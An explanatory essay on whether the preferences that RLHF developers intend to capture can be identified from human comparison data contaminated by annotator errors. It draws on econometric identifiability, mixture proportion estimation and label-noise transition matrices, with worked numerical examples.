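# Can intended preferences be identified from contaminated human feedback?

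## What it means to identify a preference from feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Usually, a person reads a question with two candidate answers and marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the system to produce answers that score well.

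*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared video clips a second or two long. OpenAI later applied the method to its language model InstructGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic still uses preference data, which its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists among the texts used in training.

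*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example of a comparison. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source because political positions change. The person chooses the second answer, and the reward model receives only that choice, not the reason for it. The person may have known the right name, liked the caution, assumed the longer answer was better, or clicked without reading.

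The target preference, or intended preference, is the one the developer wants the learner to recover. The feedback channel is the process that turns target preferences into recorded feedback, including people's errors, the interface and the choice of annotators. Contamination is any part of the feedback that does not come from the target preference. The same preferences can produce different data through different channels. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three interfaces, which force a choice between two answers, let annotators abstain, or ask the same annotator the same question twice.

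A developer sees feedback only after any contamination has occurred. If some of it were known to be clean, the developer could use it to check the rest. Without any known clean feedback, the problem is harder, and it matters whether even unlimited feedback would reveal the intended preferences.

### One percentage, several explanations

Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A over answer B. Suppose also that each annotator has a true label, A or B, and that the channel records the opposite label with probability *e*, the noise rate, which is the same for everyone and for both labels. Let *p* be the share of annotators whose true label is A. Recorded votes for A then come from two groups: people who prefer A and whose label survived, a share *p*(1 − *e*), and people who prefer B and whose label flipped, a share (1 − *p*)*e*. Adding them gives

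0.7 = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

This is one equation with two unknowns. If *e* = 0, the labels are accurate and 70% of annotators prefer A. If *e* = 0.3, then *p* = 1, so every annotator prefers A and every vote for B is an error. If *e* = 0.7, then *p* = 0, so every annotator prefers B and the channel reverses most of their answers, as could happen if the buttons were badly labelled. All three explanations predict a 70% vote for A, so they fit the data equally well.

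More annotators would let us estimate the 70% on the left-hand side of the equation more precisely, but would not help us separate *e* from *p* on the right. The usual 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way with 100 annotators and about one with 10,000. The economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish errors that come from finite samples from limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations" (Basse and Bojinov, 2020, *A general theory of identification*).

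Basse and Bojinov's definition starts from the set of all situations one is willing to consider, here all pairs (*e*, *p*). One map takes each situation to what an observer would see given unlimited data, here the share of votes for A. A second map takes it to the target, here *p*. The target is identifiable if any two situations that look the same to the observer also have the same target value. One target value can still produce different observations. For example, a population that unanimously prefers A will produce 100% votes for A through a perfect channel and 70% through a channel with *e* = 0.3. That alone would not prevent identification, but other populations can also produce 70%, so *p* is not identifiable.

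Identifiability can also depend on the observed data. Suppose the channel records more labels correctly than incorrectly, so *e* is below one half. If every recorded vote were for A, the equation would have only one solution, *e* = 0 and *p* = 1, and the target would be identifiable from that observation, whereas it is not identifiable when 70% of the recorded votes are for A.

When two situations produce the same distribution of data, no analysis of those data can tell them apart. In Saravanan and colleagues' formulation, any test applied to the labels gives the wrong answer at least half the time in one of the two situations, so no test has a lower worst-case error rate than a coin toss.

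Identifiability does not guarantee that learning will be easy, either. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives the example of a person who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. If the preference is continuous, meaning that it does not jump when the options change slightly, then knowing the person's choice between every pair of fractions in that range would establish that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any finite number of choices, some continuous preference fits them all and still ranks 0 above 1. The paper's remedy is to assume more about the preference, for instance that it respects some obvious ordering of the options.

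### Identified sets and the assumptions that shrink them

Failing to identify the target exactly is different from learning nothing. The identified set contains every value of the target that is consistent with the observable distribution and the stated assumptions. When it has shrunk to one value, economists speak of point identification. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends working out the set from the data alone and then adding assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion each one supplies. For the 70% vote the exercise looks like this:

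| Assumption about errors | Possible share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| None; the two labels may flip at different rates | anything from 0 to 100% |
| Both labels flip at the same rate | 0 to 30%, or 70 to 100% |
| Same rate, below one half | 70 to 100% |
| Same rate, at most 10% | 70 to 75% |
| Same rate, exactly 5% | 72.2% |
| No errors | 70% |

Lopsided errors like those in the first row are easy to imagine, for example if A appears first on the screen and careless annotators pick whatever comes first. *CleanRM* (2026) gives a general formula for the share of annotators who prefer A: take the recorded share, subtract the rate at which true preferences for B are recorded as A, and divide by one minus the sum of the two flip rates. If all true preferences for A are recorded correctly and 40% of those for B are recorded as A, a 70% vote for A means that (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6, or half, of the annotators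 prefer A. *CleanRM* estimates the two flip rates with the help of a small amount of clean feedback.

In the third row, we can conclude that most annotators prefer A, but the exact share remains uncertain. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, prove a related result for a single person who chooses one option from each of many randomly drawn pairs. Under some regularity conditions, enough choices reveal the person's whole ranking if they pick the option they prefer in each pair more than half the time. The experimenter does not need to know the error rates. The result still requires some restriction on the possible preferences, because a person who is indifferent between all the options could have made any choices.

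The 5% row has a precedent in the work of Christiano and colleagues, who assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random. Half of those random answers would match the true preference anyway, so this amounts to a 5% flip rate. They sensibly reasoned that people make some mistakes even when one option is far better. But the figure was still an assumption, and a developer who chose 20% would infer 75% from the same vote.

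Data can contradict some assumptions of this kind. A 70% vote, for example, rules out a flip rate of exactly 40%, because that would require *p* = 1.5, which is impossible. No vote can contradict the assumption of no errors, because every possible vote matches some *p*. Molinari calls assumptions like this non-refutable, meaning that they can shrink the identified set, even to a point, but can never leave it empty. Her example concerns missing data. Suppose a fifth of the annotators skip the comparison and 70% of the rest choose A. If the skippers would have voted like everyone else, the full share is 70%. If nobody knows how they would have voted, it could be anywhere between 56% and 76%, and the recorded votes cannot show whether the skippers would have voted like everyone else.

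An untestable assumption can be true, but it is dangerous to forget that the answer came from whoever made the assumption. The economist Charles Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", restated in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, says that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) rejects the common reply that scientists always face several hypotheses that fit the data and can reasonably choose the simplest. He knows of no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he objects that the reply ignores what the conclusion will be used for. His point seems right for human feedback. The simplest reading of the vote is that the labels contain no errors and mean what they appear to mean, but anyone who has watched people label data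 knows that they make mistakes.

### Three meanings of "intended"

The equation treats each annotator's true label as a plain fact, but "true label" could mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence.

The intended preference could be what the person would have answered without a slip. If someone preferred A but pressed the wrong key, asking again will usually reveal the intended answer. Repetition doesn't correct every error, though. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and momentary lapses such as those caused by fatigue. Only the lapses change from one attempt to the next, so an annotator who misunderstands the subject will give the same wrong label again.

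It could instead be what the person would hold on reflection, after checking the facts or noticing that an answer flattered them. In this sense a label can be deliberate, stable and still contaminated. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the difficulty as a moral dilemma: what does it mean to recover someone's true preference when it differs from the one they expressed? Somebody has to decide which kinds of reflection count, and that is a normative assumption, one about what is error and what is preference that the observations cannot supply. (There is an impossibility theorem to this effect for observed behaviour in general.)

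There may also be no settled preference to find. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. The paper also reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing preference data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, but it does not show that the new verdicts are right, because annotators can be consistently wrong. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check.

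Finally, the target could be what a group wants jointly. Even a perfectly accurate 70–30 split does not determine what the group wants, because turning many preferences into one requires an aggregation rule. The choice of group also matters. The InstructGPT labelers were judging answers to other people's prompts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that a user's intent could differ from a labeler's interpretation of it.

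These meanings can give different results for a single comparison. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A and nobody chooses by mistake, but 30 of the 70 choose it because it contains a false claim stated with great confidence, and they would switch to B if they checked. Then 70% prefer A in the first sense, but only 40% do in the second, so the majority prefers B.

### From shares to scores

A reward model needs scores, and a vote share is not a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward *r* and that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

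P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

The expression on the right is the logistic function. It gives a 50% chance of choosing A when the rewards are equal, and the chance approaches 100% as A's reward increases relative to the other option's. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. A 70% chance of choosing A corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

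Rewards of 0.85 and 0 fit that figure, and so do 100.85 and 100. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so strictly speaking the reward function is never identifiable from them. This gap is harmless because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer changes neither their ranking nor which behaviour earns the most reward. Developers fix the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, rescaled their rewards to average zero.

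Contamination creates a different kind of ambiguity, which no convention can remove. If the 70% vote for A is free of errors, the reward difference is 0.85. If a tenth of the labels flipped, the share who prefer A is 75% and the difference is 1.10. As the assumed flip rate approaches 30%, the difference grows without limit. The vote could also be consistent with everyone preferring B, in which case the difference has the opposite sign.

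The Bradley–Terry formula does not settle which of these readings is correct, because it is itself an assumption about how choices are made. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) argue in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparison data encode the probability of preferring one answer to another, whatever process produced it. For a single pair of answers, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 matches some reward difference, so a 70% vote is not evidence for or against the model. The model can be tested only when at least three answers are all compared with one another. Under the model, the odds of choosing A over C must equal the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C.

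## Separating a mixture when no pure sample exists

Developers cannot separate preferences from errors using vote shares alone, but they usually also record the question, the two answers and often the time the annotator took. If errors leave a different pattern in this information than real preferences do, the records are a mixture of two distributions, which a developer could try to separate.

Statisticians call the simplest version of this problem mixture proportion estimation. It starts from the equation

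*F* = (1 − *k*)*G* + *kH*.

Here *F*, the distribution of all the records, is a mixture of two distributions, *G* and *H*, and *k* is the share that comes from *H*. We can sample *F* and *H* but never *G*, and we want to estimate *k*. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of estimating how many Facebook users like a product. Clicking "like" is a reliable sign that someone likes the product, but many people who like it never click.

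With contaminated feedback, *H* can be the contamination. Suppose that some annotators click at random. We know without any clean feedback that their votes split evenly between A and B. *F* is the recorded vote, 70% for A and 30% for B, and *G* is the unknown vote of the attentive annotators. If nobody clicks at random, the attentive annotators split 70–30. If a third of annotators do, the attentive ones split 80–20. If 60% do, random clicks account for all the votes for B, and the attentive annotators all vote for A. The share of random clickers cannot exceed 60%, because they would then cast more votes for B than the 30% recorded.

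The same argument works for any *F* and *H*. Write *f*, *g* and *h* for the probabilities (or densities) that the three distributions give to an outcome. Solving the equation for the unknown ingredient gives

*g* = (*f* − *kh*)/(1 − *k*).

Probabilities cannot be negative, so *k* cannot exceed *f*/*h* for any outcome that *H* can produce. The maximal proportion of *H* in *F* is therefore the lowest value of *f*/*h* (strictly, its infimum, because the ratio may approach a lower bound without reaching it). In the vote, the ratio is 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so *H* can make up at most 60% of *F*.

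Every smaller *k* also works, because we can always count some of *H* as part of the unknown ingredient *G*. Jain and colleagues prove that every proportion from just above zero to the maximum fits the data equally well. The likelihood falls only above that maximum.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, removed the ambiguity by assuming that *G* is irreducible with respect to *H*, meaning that *G* cannot itself be written as a mixture that includes *H*. The true *k* must then be the largest possible one. This assumption is severe for a single vote, because it holds only if the attentive annotators are unanimous. If they split 80–20, we could redescribe 40% of their votes as random clicks, half for each answer.

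With extra information, a weaker assumption is enough. Suppose the developer also records response times, and random clickers sometimes answer a long comparison within a second, while attentive annotators never do. Then all the answers given within a second come from random clickers, and the developer can calculate *k* from how often these answers occur. This works however much the attentive annotators disagree about A and B.

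### Two contaminated piles

A developer often has no pure sample of either component of the mixture. If the developer sorts comparisons by their recorded labels, "first better" and "second better", each group contains some comparisons that belong in the other. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in nuclear physics. Neutron detectors also respond to gamma rays, and even when the source emits only gamma rays, they pick up some background neutrons.

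Let *P*₁ be the distribution of comparisons whose true label is "first better", and *P*₂ the distribution of those whose true label is "second better". The two piles have distributions

*F*₁ = (1 − *c*₁)*P*₁ + *c*₁*P*₂ and *F*₂ = (1 − *c*₂)*P*₂ + *c*₂*P*₁.

The contamination shares *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the fractions of the first and second piles that are mislabelled. They differ from noise rates, which are the fractions of each true class whose labels flip. The equations also assume that mislabelled comparisons are a random sample of their true class, which means annotators are no more likely to err on hard comparisons than on easy ones.

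Blanchard and colleagues need two conditions for a unique solution. One is that *c*₁ + *c*₂ is below 1, which means roughly that most labels are right, though one pile may still be mostly wrong if the other is clean enough. Without this condition, we could swap *P*₁ and *P*₂ and get another solution, in which the annotators mostly press the wrong button.

The other condition is mutual irreducibility, which means that neither *P*₁ nor *P*₂ contains a hidden share of the other. In preference data, there would have to be some kinds of comparison for which people truly prefer the first answer almost without exception, and others for which they truly prefer the second. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, consider a slightly stronger condition reasonable for many tasks. Their example is handwritten digits, because some people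 write clearly enough that nobody could mistake one digit for another. (A case whose true label is certain is called an anchor point.)

Here is a small example. Suppose that we sort comparisons by which answer cites a source, and find the following:

| Recorded label | Only the second answer cites a source | Both or neither do | Only the first answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First better" | 20% | 30% | 50% |
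| "Second better" | 60% | 30% | 10% |

To clean the first pile, we subtract as much of the second pile from it as we can without making any entry negative. The ratios of the first row to the second are 1/3, 1 and 5, so the most we can subtract is a third of the second pile. Subtracting a third of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and rescaling the remainder to sum to 1 gives *P*₁ = (0, 0.3, 0.7). In the other direction, the smallest ratio is 1/5, and the same steps give *P*₂ = (0.7, 0.3, 0).

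The contamination shares are not simply 1/3 and 1/5, because what we subtracted was itself contaminated. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two maximal proportions, Blanchard and colleagues show that

*c*₁ = *m*₁(1 − *m*₂)/(1 − *m*₁*m*₂) and *c*₂ = *m*₂(1 − *m*₁)/(1 − *m*₁*m*₂).

This gives *c*₁ = 2/7 and *c*₂ = 1/7. As a check, five sevenths of (0, 0.3, 0.7) plus two sevenths of (0.7, 0.3, 0) is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the first row of the table.

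Suppose instead that a sixth of each pile is wrong, with *P*₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and *P*₂ = (0.7, 0.3, 0). Mixing these in the stated shares also reproduces both rows exactly. In the first solution, every choice of an answer without a source over an answer with one is an error, but in the second, some people really do prefer the unsourced answer, perhaps because the other answer's source is irrelevant.

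If we require only that total contamination is below 1, the possible pairs (*c*₁, *c*₂) fill a quadrilateral. Its corners here are (0, 0), (1/3, 0), (0, 1/5) and (2/7, 1/7). To see what this means for the 70% vote, let A now be whichever answer appears first, and suppose that 70% of all labels favour A. The true share for A is 0.7(1 − *c*₁) + 0.3*c*₂, so each solution gives a different share:

| Explanation | Wrong labels for A | Wrong labels for B | Share who truly prefer A |
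|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Only labels for B are contaminated | 0 | 1/5 | 76% |
| Both piles equally contaminated | 1/6 | 1/6 | 63% |
| Mutually irreducible solution | 2/7 | 1/7 | 54% |
| Only labels for A are contaminated | 1/3 | 0 | 47% |

The identified set runs from 47% to 76%. The vote alone allowed anything from 0 to 100% when the two labels could flip at different rates. The range is narrower now because the two piles look different, and very heavy contamination would have made them look alike. It still does not tell us which answer the majority prefers. (For votes on a single pair of answers, the sources would be the same every time, so the developer would need information that varies from vote to vote, such as response times.)

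### Choosing the noisiest explanation

Blanchard and colleagues prove that any two different observed distributions have exactly one solution that meets both of their conditions. It is the corner of the quadrilateral with the greatest total contamination. It is also the solution that puts the two clean distributions furthest apart, because subtracting one mixture equation from the other gives

*P*₁ − *P*₂ = (*F*₁ − *F*₂)/(1 − *c*₁ − *c*₂),

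and the right-hand side grows with the contamination. For this reason they call the solution "maximal denoising". In the example, 40% of one observed distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For the clean distributions the figure is 70%.

Every pair of different distributions has such a solution, so no data can contradict mutual irreducibility in this model. In Molinari's terms, the assumption is non-refutable. Jain and colleagues take the equivalent step in the simpler problem where one ingredient is known. They call the maximal proportion a "canonical form" that can represent every mixture, and they acknowledge that choosing it removes the ambiguity by convention.

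Blanchard and colleagues also argue for choosing this solution over the others. They consider rules that take two observed distributions and return a solution, and require four properties. The rule should work for any two different distributions (universality). Swapping the two distributions should swap the answers (symmetry). The estimated contamination should not jump when the true contamination changes slightly (continuity). And if the rule ever returns a pair of distributions as clean, it should still recover that pair after a small amount of mixing (stability). They prove that only maximal denoising has all four.

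Other rules are possible if one property is dropped. A rule that always gives zero contamination is universal, symmetric and continuous, but it is not stable, because it would classify a slightly mixed pair as clean. A rule restricted to bell curves may give a different solution, but it is not universal.

The theorem is about which rule to use, and it gives no reason to think that the true distributions are mutually irreducible. If they were (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.3, 0), maximal denoising would return the wrong answer however much data we collected, even though it has all four properties. Universality seems the easiest of the four to give up, because a developer who knows something about the annotators has little need for a rule that also works on unrelated problems, such as those involving neutrons.

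Maximal denoising also seems a poor default for preferences in particular. It attributes as much of the disagreement to error as the data allow, so it can erase a minority taste. In the example, it implies that nobody ever prefers an unsourced answer to a sourced one, although the evidence shows only that few people do.

Some conclusions don't depend on which solution we choose. Blanchard and colleagues show that contamination of this kind preserves the order of the likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each comparison points to one class over the other. In the example, the recorded share for A is 44% when only B cites a source, 70% when both or neither do, and 92% when only A does. Maximal denoising changes these to 0, 54 and 100%, and the equal-contamination solution changes them to 20, 63 and 100%, so both keep the order. But a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula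 uses the shares themselves, not just their order, so it would learn different rewards from each solution.

The method can work well when its assumptions hold. Blanchard and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten 3s and 8s, after mislabelling 10% of one set and 25% of the other. With 2,000 images in each set, their main estimator estimated the error rates at 13% and 26%. An alternative estimator, based on the highest and lowest predicted probabilities of a label, gave 11% and 6%, so the choice of estimator mattered even in this test. Clear digits are common, and the experimenters added the errors at random, as the model requires, but preference data may lack either clear examples or random errors.

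### When the classes overlap everywhere

If *G* does contain a hidden share of *H*, the standard estimators will overstate *k*. The size of the bias follows from dividing the mixture equation by *h*, which gives *f*/*h* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*/*h*. Taking the lowest value of both sides shows that

maximal proportion = *k* + (1 − *k*) × (hidden share of *H* in *G*).

*Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of this in which the true proportion is 0.5 and existing methods would estimate 0.7. Similarly, if the random clickers make up a third of annotators and the attentive annotators split 80–20, the hidden share is 40%, and the estimate of the random clickers' share is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 60%. We would conclude that the attentive annotators all prefer A, although a fifth of them prefer B.

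Irreducibility can be hard to predict. Two bell curves of equal width with different centres are mutually irreducible, however close the centres are. If one curve is twice as wide as the other, it contains a share of the narrower one wherever their centres are. That share is 42% when the centres are one standard deviation of the narrower curve apart, and about 0.1% when they are six apart.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) describes three real settings where the assumption is likely to fail. Background radiation can cover every energy that a radioactive source emits. People underreport some health conditions regardless of their other characteristics. In marketing, no set of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain. Preferences look most like the marketing case, because it is hard to describe a kind of comparison on which everyone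 would agree, especially using only a few features of the answers. The disagreements among InstructGPT's labelers could reflect errors, real differences in preference, or both.

Zhu and colleagues replace irreducibility with knowledge about part of the data. Take any set of outcomes that *H* can produce, and let *s* be the highest probability, for any outcome in the set, that a record with that outcome came from *H*. They prove that

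*k* = *s* × (lowest value of *f*/*h* in the set).

Irreducibility is the special case in which the set contains every such outcome and *s* = 1. In the random-clicker example, the set could contain only the votes for B. Suppose the developer interviewed the people who chose B and learned that five in nine had clicked at random. Then *k* = 5/9 × 0.6 = 1/3, and 80% of attentive annotators prefer A.

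If the developer knew only that at most 80% of the votes for B were random, the same calculation would give 48% instead of 33%. This is still too high, but closer than the 60% we get from assuming irreducibility. Zhu and colleagues prove that a valid upper bound never increases the asymptotic bias, even when it is loose. Their algorithm uses the bound to discard some of the mixed sample at random, applies an ordinary estimator to the rest, and multiplies the result by the fraction it kept.

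To get the bound, Zhu and colleagues suggest using an annotator who is an expert on some of the cases and can label them fully. That would help a developer who trusts an expert on, say, chemistry questions, but it requires some feedback known to be clean. Yao and colleagues avoid needing clean feedback by moving a small part of *G* into *H*, so that irreducibility holds for the new ingredients, and estimating the new proportion instead. In their example, this reduces the error from 0.2 to about 0.01. The new proportion is close to the old one only if the part they move is small, and they have to choose that part without seeing *G*.

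### Errors that depend on the comparison

These results for the two piles all assume that mislabelled comparisons are a random sample of their class. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference data usually violate this assumption, because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. The paper also reports that a program for finding label errors flagged 39% of the comparisons (125,334 of 321,600) in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference data, as possible errors. Some of the flagged labels may instead record unusual preferences.

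Maximal denoising can miss errors that cluster on hard comparisons. Suppose the true classes are equally common and have distributions (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, 0), so they are mutually irreducible. Annotators make no mistakes when only one answer cites a source, but guess when both or neither do, which is the middle category. Half of the comparisons in that category then end up in the wrong pile, so 15% of each pile is wrong. But equal numbers move in each direction, so each pile has the same distribution as its true class. The formula gives *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 0, and we would conclude that the labels contain no errors.

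A developer who has some clean feedback can allow for errors of this kind. *CleanRM* lets the two flip rates vary from one comparison to the next, and proves that its estimates converge to the true rates under certain conditions. One condition is that almost every comparison has close neighbours in the clean data, and that these neighbours include examples of both true preferences. Without clean data, the developer would need some other restriction on how the error rate varies.

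### More than two classes

Annotators may also think two answers are equally good. If the interface lets them say so, there are three piles and three true classes. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2019) extends the theory to any number of classes. Its main condition is joint irreducibility, which means that no mixture of some of the classes contains a hidden share of any mixture of the others. This is stronger than requiring every pair of classes to be mutually irreducible.

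The stronger condition can fail for ties. Suppose the comparisons people truly consider equal have the distribution (0.35, 0.3, 0.35). This is an equal mixture of (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3, 0), so a group of true ties would look the same as a group in which half the people prefer the first answer and half prefer the second. Joint irreducibility requires true ties to have some distinguishing feature, such as nearly identical answers.

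Katz-Samuels and colleagues also need a condition on the contamination, which replaces the requirement that the total be below 1. It must be possible to recover each true class by subtracting small multiples of the other piles from its own pile. Random clicking satisfies this condition if it adds the same blend of comparisons to every pile, even in different amounts, as long as no pile consists entirely of random clicks.

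A weaker condition is enough to recover the classes without knowing which is which. There must be at least as many piles as classes, and the piles must mix the classes in sufficiently different proportions. Two piles are therefore never enough for three classes. Ghafouri and colleagues describe people who have no preference. If these people form a third class and the interface offers only two buttons, this theory gives no way to separate them from the rest.

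### How much data it takes

So far we have assumed unlimited data. Blanchard, Lee and Scott gave an estimator that converges to the maximal proportion for any *F* and *H*, but they also proved that for any estimator and any rate, however slow, there are distributions for which the estimator converges more slowly than that rate.

The proportion can be hard to estimate because the lowest value of *f*/*h* may occur only among very rare outcomes. Suppose two bell curves of equal width have centres half a standard deviation apart. They are mutually irreducible, so in theory unlimited data would reveal the proportion. In practice, we would need outcomes that are common under *H* and almost impossible under *G*. The region where *g* is below 5% of *h* contains about five in every billion draws from *H*. With a million comparisons, we would probably see none of them, and irreducibility would help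 little.

Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, showed that the error shrinks at roughly the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size, under the stronger assumption that *H* sometimes produces outcomes that *G* never does. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, proved a similar rate for a computationally efficient algorithm. For preference data, this means that a developer needs a reasonable number of unmistakable comparisons, not just ever rarer cases in which the chance of disagreement approaches zero.

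### Independence as a substitute

Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, instead identify the classes by assuming that at least two recorded features are statistically independent within each true class. Their method also needs at least as many different mixtures as classes, which the two piles of labels provide.

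Suppose that when people truly prefer the first answer, it is the longer of the two 80% of the time and cites more sources 80% of the time, independently. When they truly prefer the second answer, both figures are 20%. In a mixture of the classes, length and sources are correlated, because each is a clue to the class. If a share *b* of the mixture comes from the first class, the covariance of the two features is

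*b*(1 − *b*) × 0.6 × 0.6.

The correlation is zero only if *b* is 0 or 1, when a single class remains. So the developer can subtract varying amounts of one pile from the other until the correlation disappears. The remainder is one of the true classes, but the developer needs other information to tell which.

Irreducibility fails in this example. The first answer is both shorter and less well sourced in 4% of the first class and 64% of the second, and both longer and better sourced in 64% of the first class and 4% of the second. Each class therefore contains a one-sixteenth share of the other. Maximal denoising would subtract too much, but assuming independence still gives the right result.

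Kanamori and colleagues stress another difference, that a developer can check independence to some extent. After constructing a candidate for a true class, the developer can test whether the two features are independent in fresh data. Irreducibility generally can't be checked this way, because it concerns an ingredient that nobody has observed. The developer can learn from the mixtures only how much of *H* could be removed, not how much was present.

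Passing the test does not prove that the candidate is right, as Kanamori and colleagues acknowledge. Longer answers probably cite more sources, whichever answer people prefer. If this adds a covariance of 0.02 within each class, the correlation disappears at *b* = 1.05, so a candidate would pass even though the developer had subtracted slightly too much.

To exclude such cases, Kanamori and colleagues also assume that dependent classes never cancel out to look independent. This is more plausible when the features take many values. Two features with two values each look independent if a single equation holds, but with ten values each, 81 equations must hold, which is unlikely to happen by accident. If length and sources are dependent within every class, probably no candidate will pass. The developer would then have no answer, but would know that the independence assumption was wrong.

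## Noise rates, anchor points and what replaces them

The two-pile method uses the share of recorded labels that are wrong. Most research on mislabelled data instead uses noise rates, the shares of true labels that the channel flips. If the flip rates are the same for all comparisons, a developer can use some comparisons to learn about the errors in others.

Let *p* be the share of annotators who truly prefer A on some comparison, and *q* the recorded share. Suppose the channel records a true A as B with probability *a*, and a true B as A with probability *b*. These probabilities make up the transition matrix:

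| | True label A | True label B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label A | 1 − *a* | *b* |
| Recorded label B | *a* | 1 − *b* |

The recorded probabilities are this matrix multiplied by the true ones. For label A, this means

*q* = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

With more labels, the matrix has more rows and columns, but the rule is the same. Researchers call this class-dependent noise because the matrix doesn't vary between comparisons. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes class-dependent noise as the standard assumption.

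### How anchor points reveal the matrix

If everyone truly prefers A in a comparison, then *p* = 1 and every vote for B is an error. The recorded split is therefore (1 − *a*, *a*), the first column of the matrix. A comparison in which everyone truly prefers B gives the second column. These two comparisons are called anchor points. With more than two labels, having one anchor point for each label determines the whole matrix.

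The developer doesn't need to know which comparisons are anchor points. If *a* + *b* is below 1, *q* rises with *p*, so the highest recorded share for A belongs to an anchor point for A, and the lowest to an anchor point for B, if such points exist.

In the earlier example with cited sources, the recorded share for A was 44% when only B cited a source, 70% when both or neither did, and 92% when only A did. If the two extremes are anchor points, *b* = 0.44 and *a* = 0.08. The true share in the middle category is then (0.70 − 0.44)/(0.92 − 0.44), or 54%. Maximal denoising gave the same figure because irreducibility also requires anchor points, or comparisons arbitrarily close to them.

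If the extremes are not anchor points, this method gives the wrong matrix. In the equal-contamination solution to the same example, 20% of people truly prefer A even when only B cites a source, and *b* is about 32%. Small errors in the matrix can also matter. In a five-class example from *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), changing two entries of the matrix, by 2% of its total, changes which class seems most likely to be true.

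With more than two labels, looking at the extremes can fail to find anchor points even when they exist. *Dual T* (2020) notes that the proof that this method works covers only binary classification. Suppose annotators can also call two answers equally good, and the channel records 40% of true ties as ties, but records 45% of true preferences for B as ties and the rest as B. The comparison with the highest share of recorded ties could then be one on which everyone prefers B. De Juan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the channel records each label more often when that label is true than when any other label is true.

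### One noise rate for all comparisons

For pairwise preferences, we can return to the single noise rate *e*, now assuming that it is below one half and the same for every comparison. As before,

*q* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

Even if everyone preferred the same answer, a share *e* of the votes would go to the other one. So *e* cannot exceed the minority share on any comparison, and the smallest minority share gives the tightest bound.

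If the most lopsided comparison splits 95 to 5, then *e* is at most 0.05. For the comparison on which 70% chose A, the true share is (0.7 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), which is 70% if *e* = 0 and 72.2% if *e* = 0.05. Every value in between is also possible. The 70% vote alone allowed anything from 70 to 100%, so most of the information comes from a different comparison:

| Most lopsided recorded split | Highest possible noise rate | True share behind a 70% vote |
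|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 30% | 70 to 100% |
| 80–20 | 20% | 70 to 83.3% |
| 90–10 | 10% | 70 to 75% |
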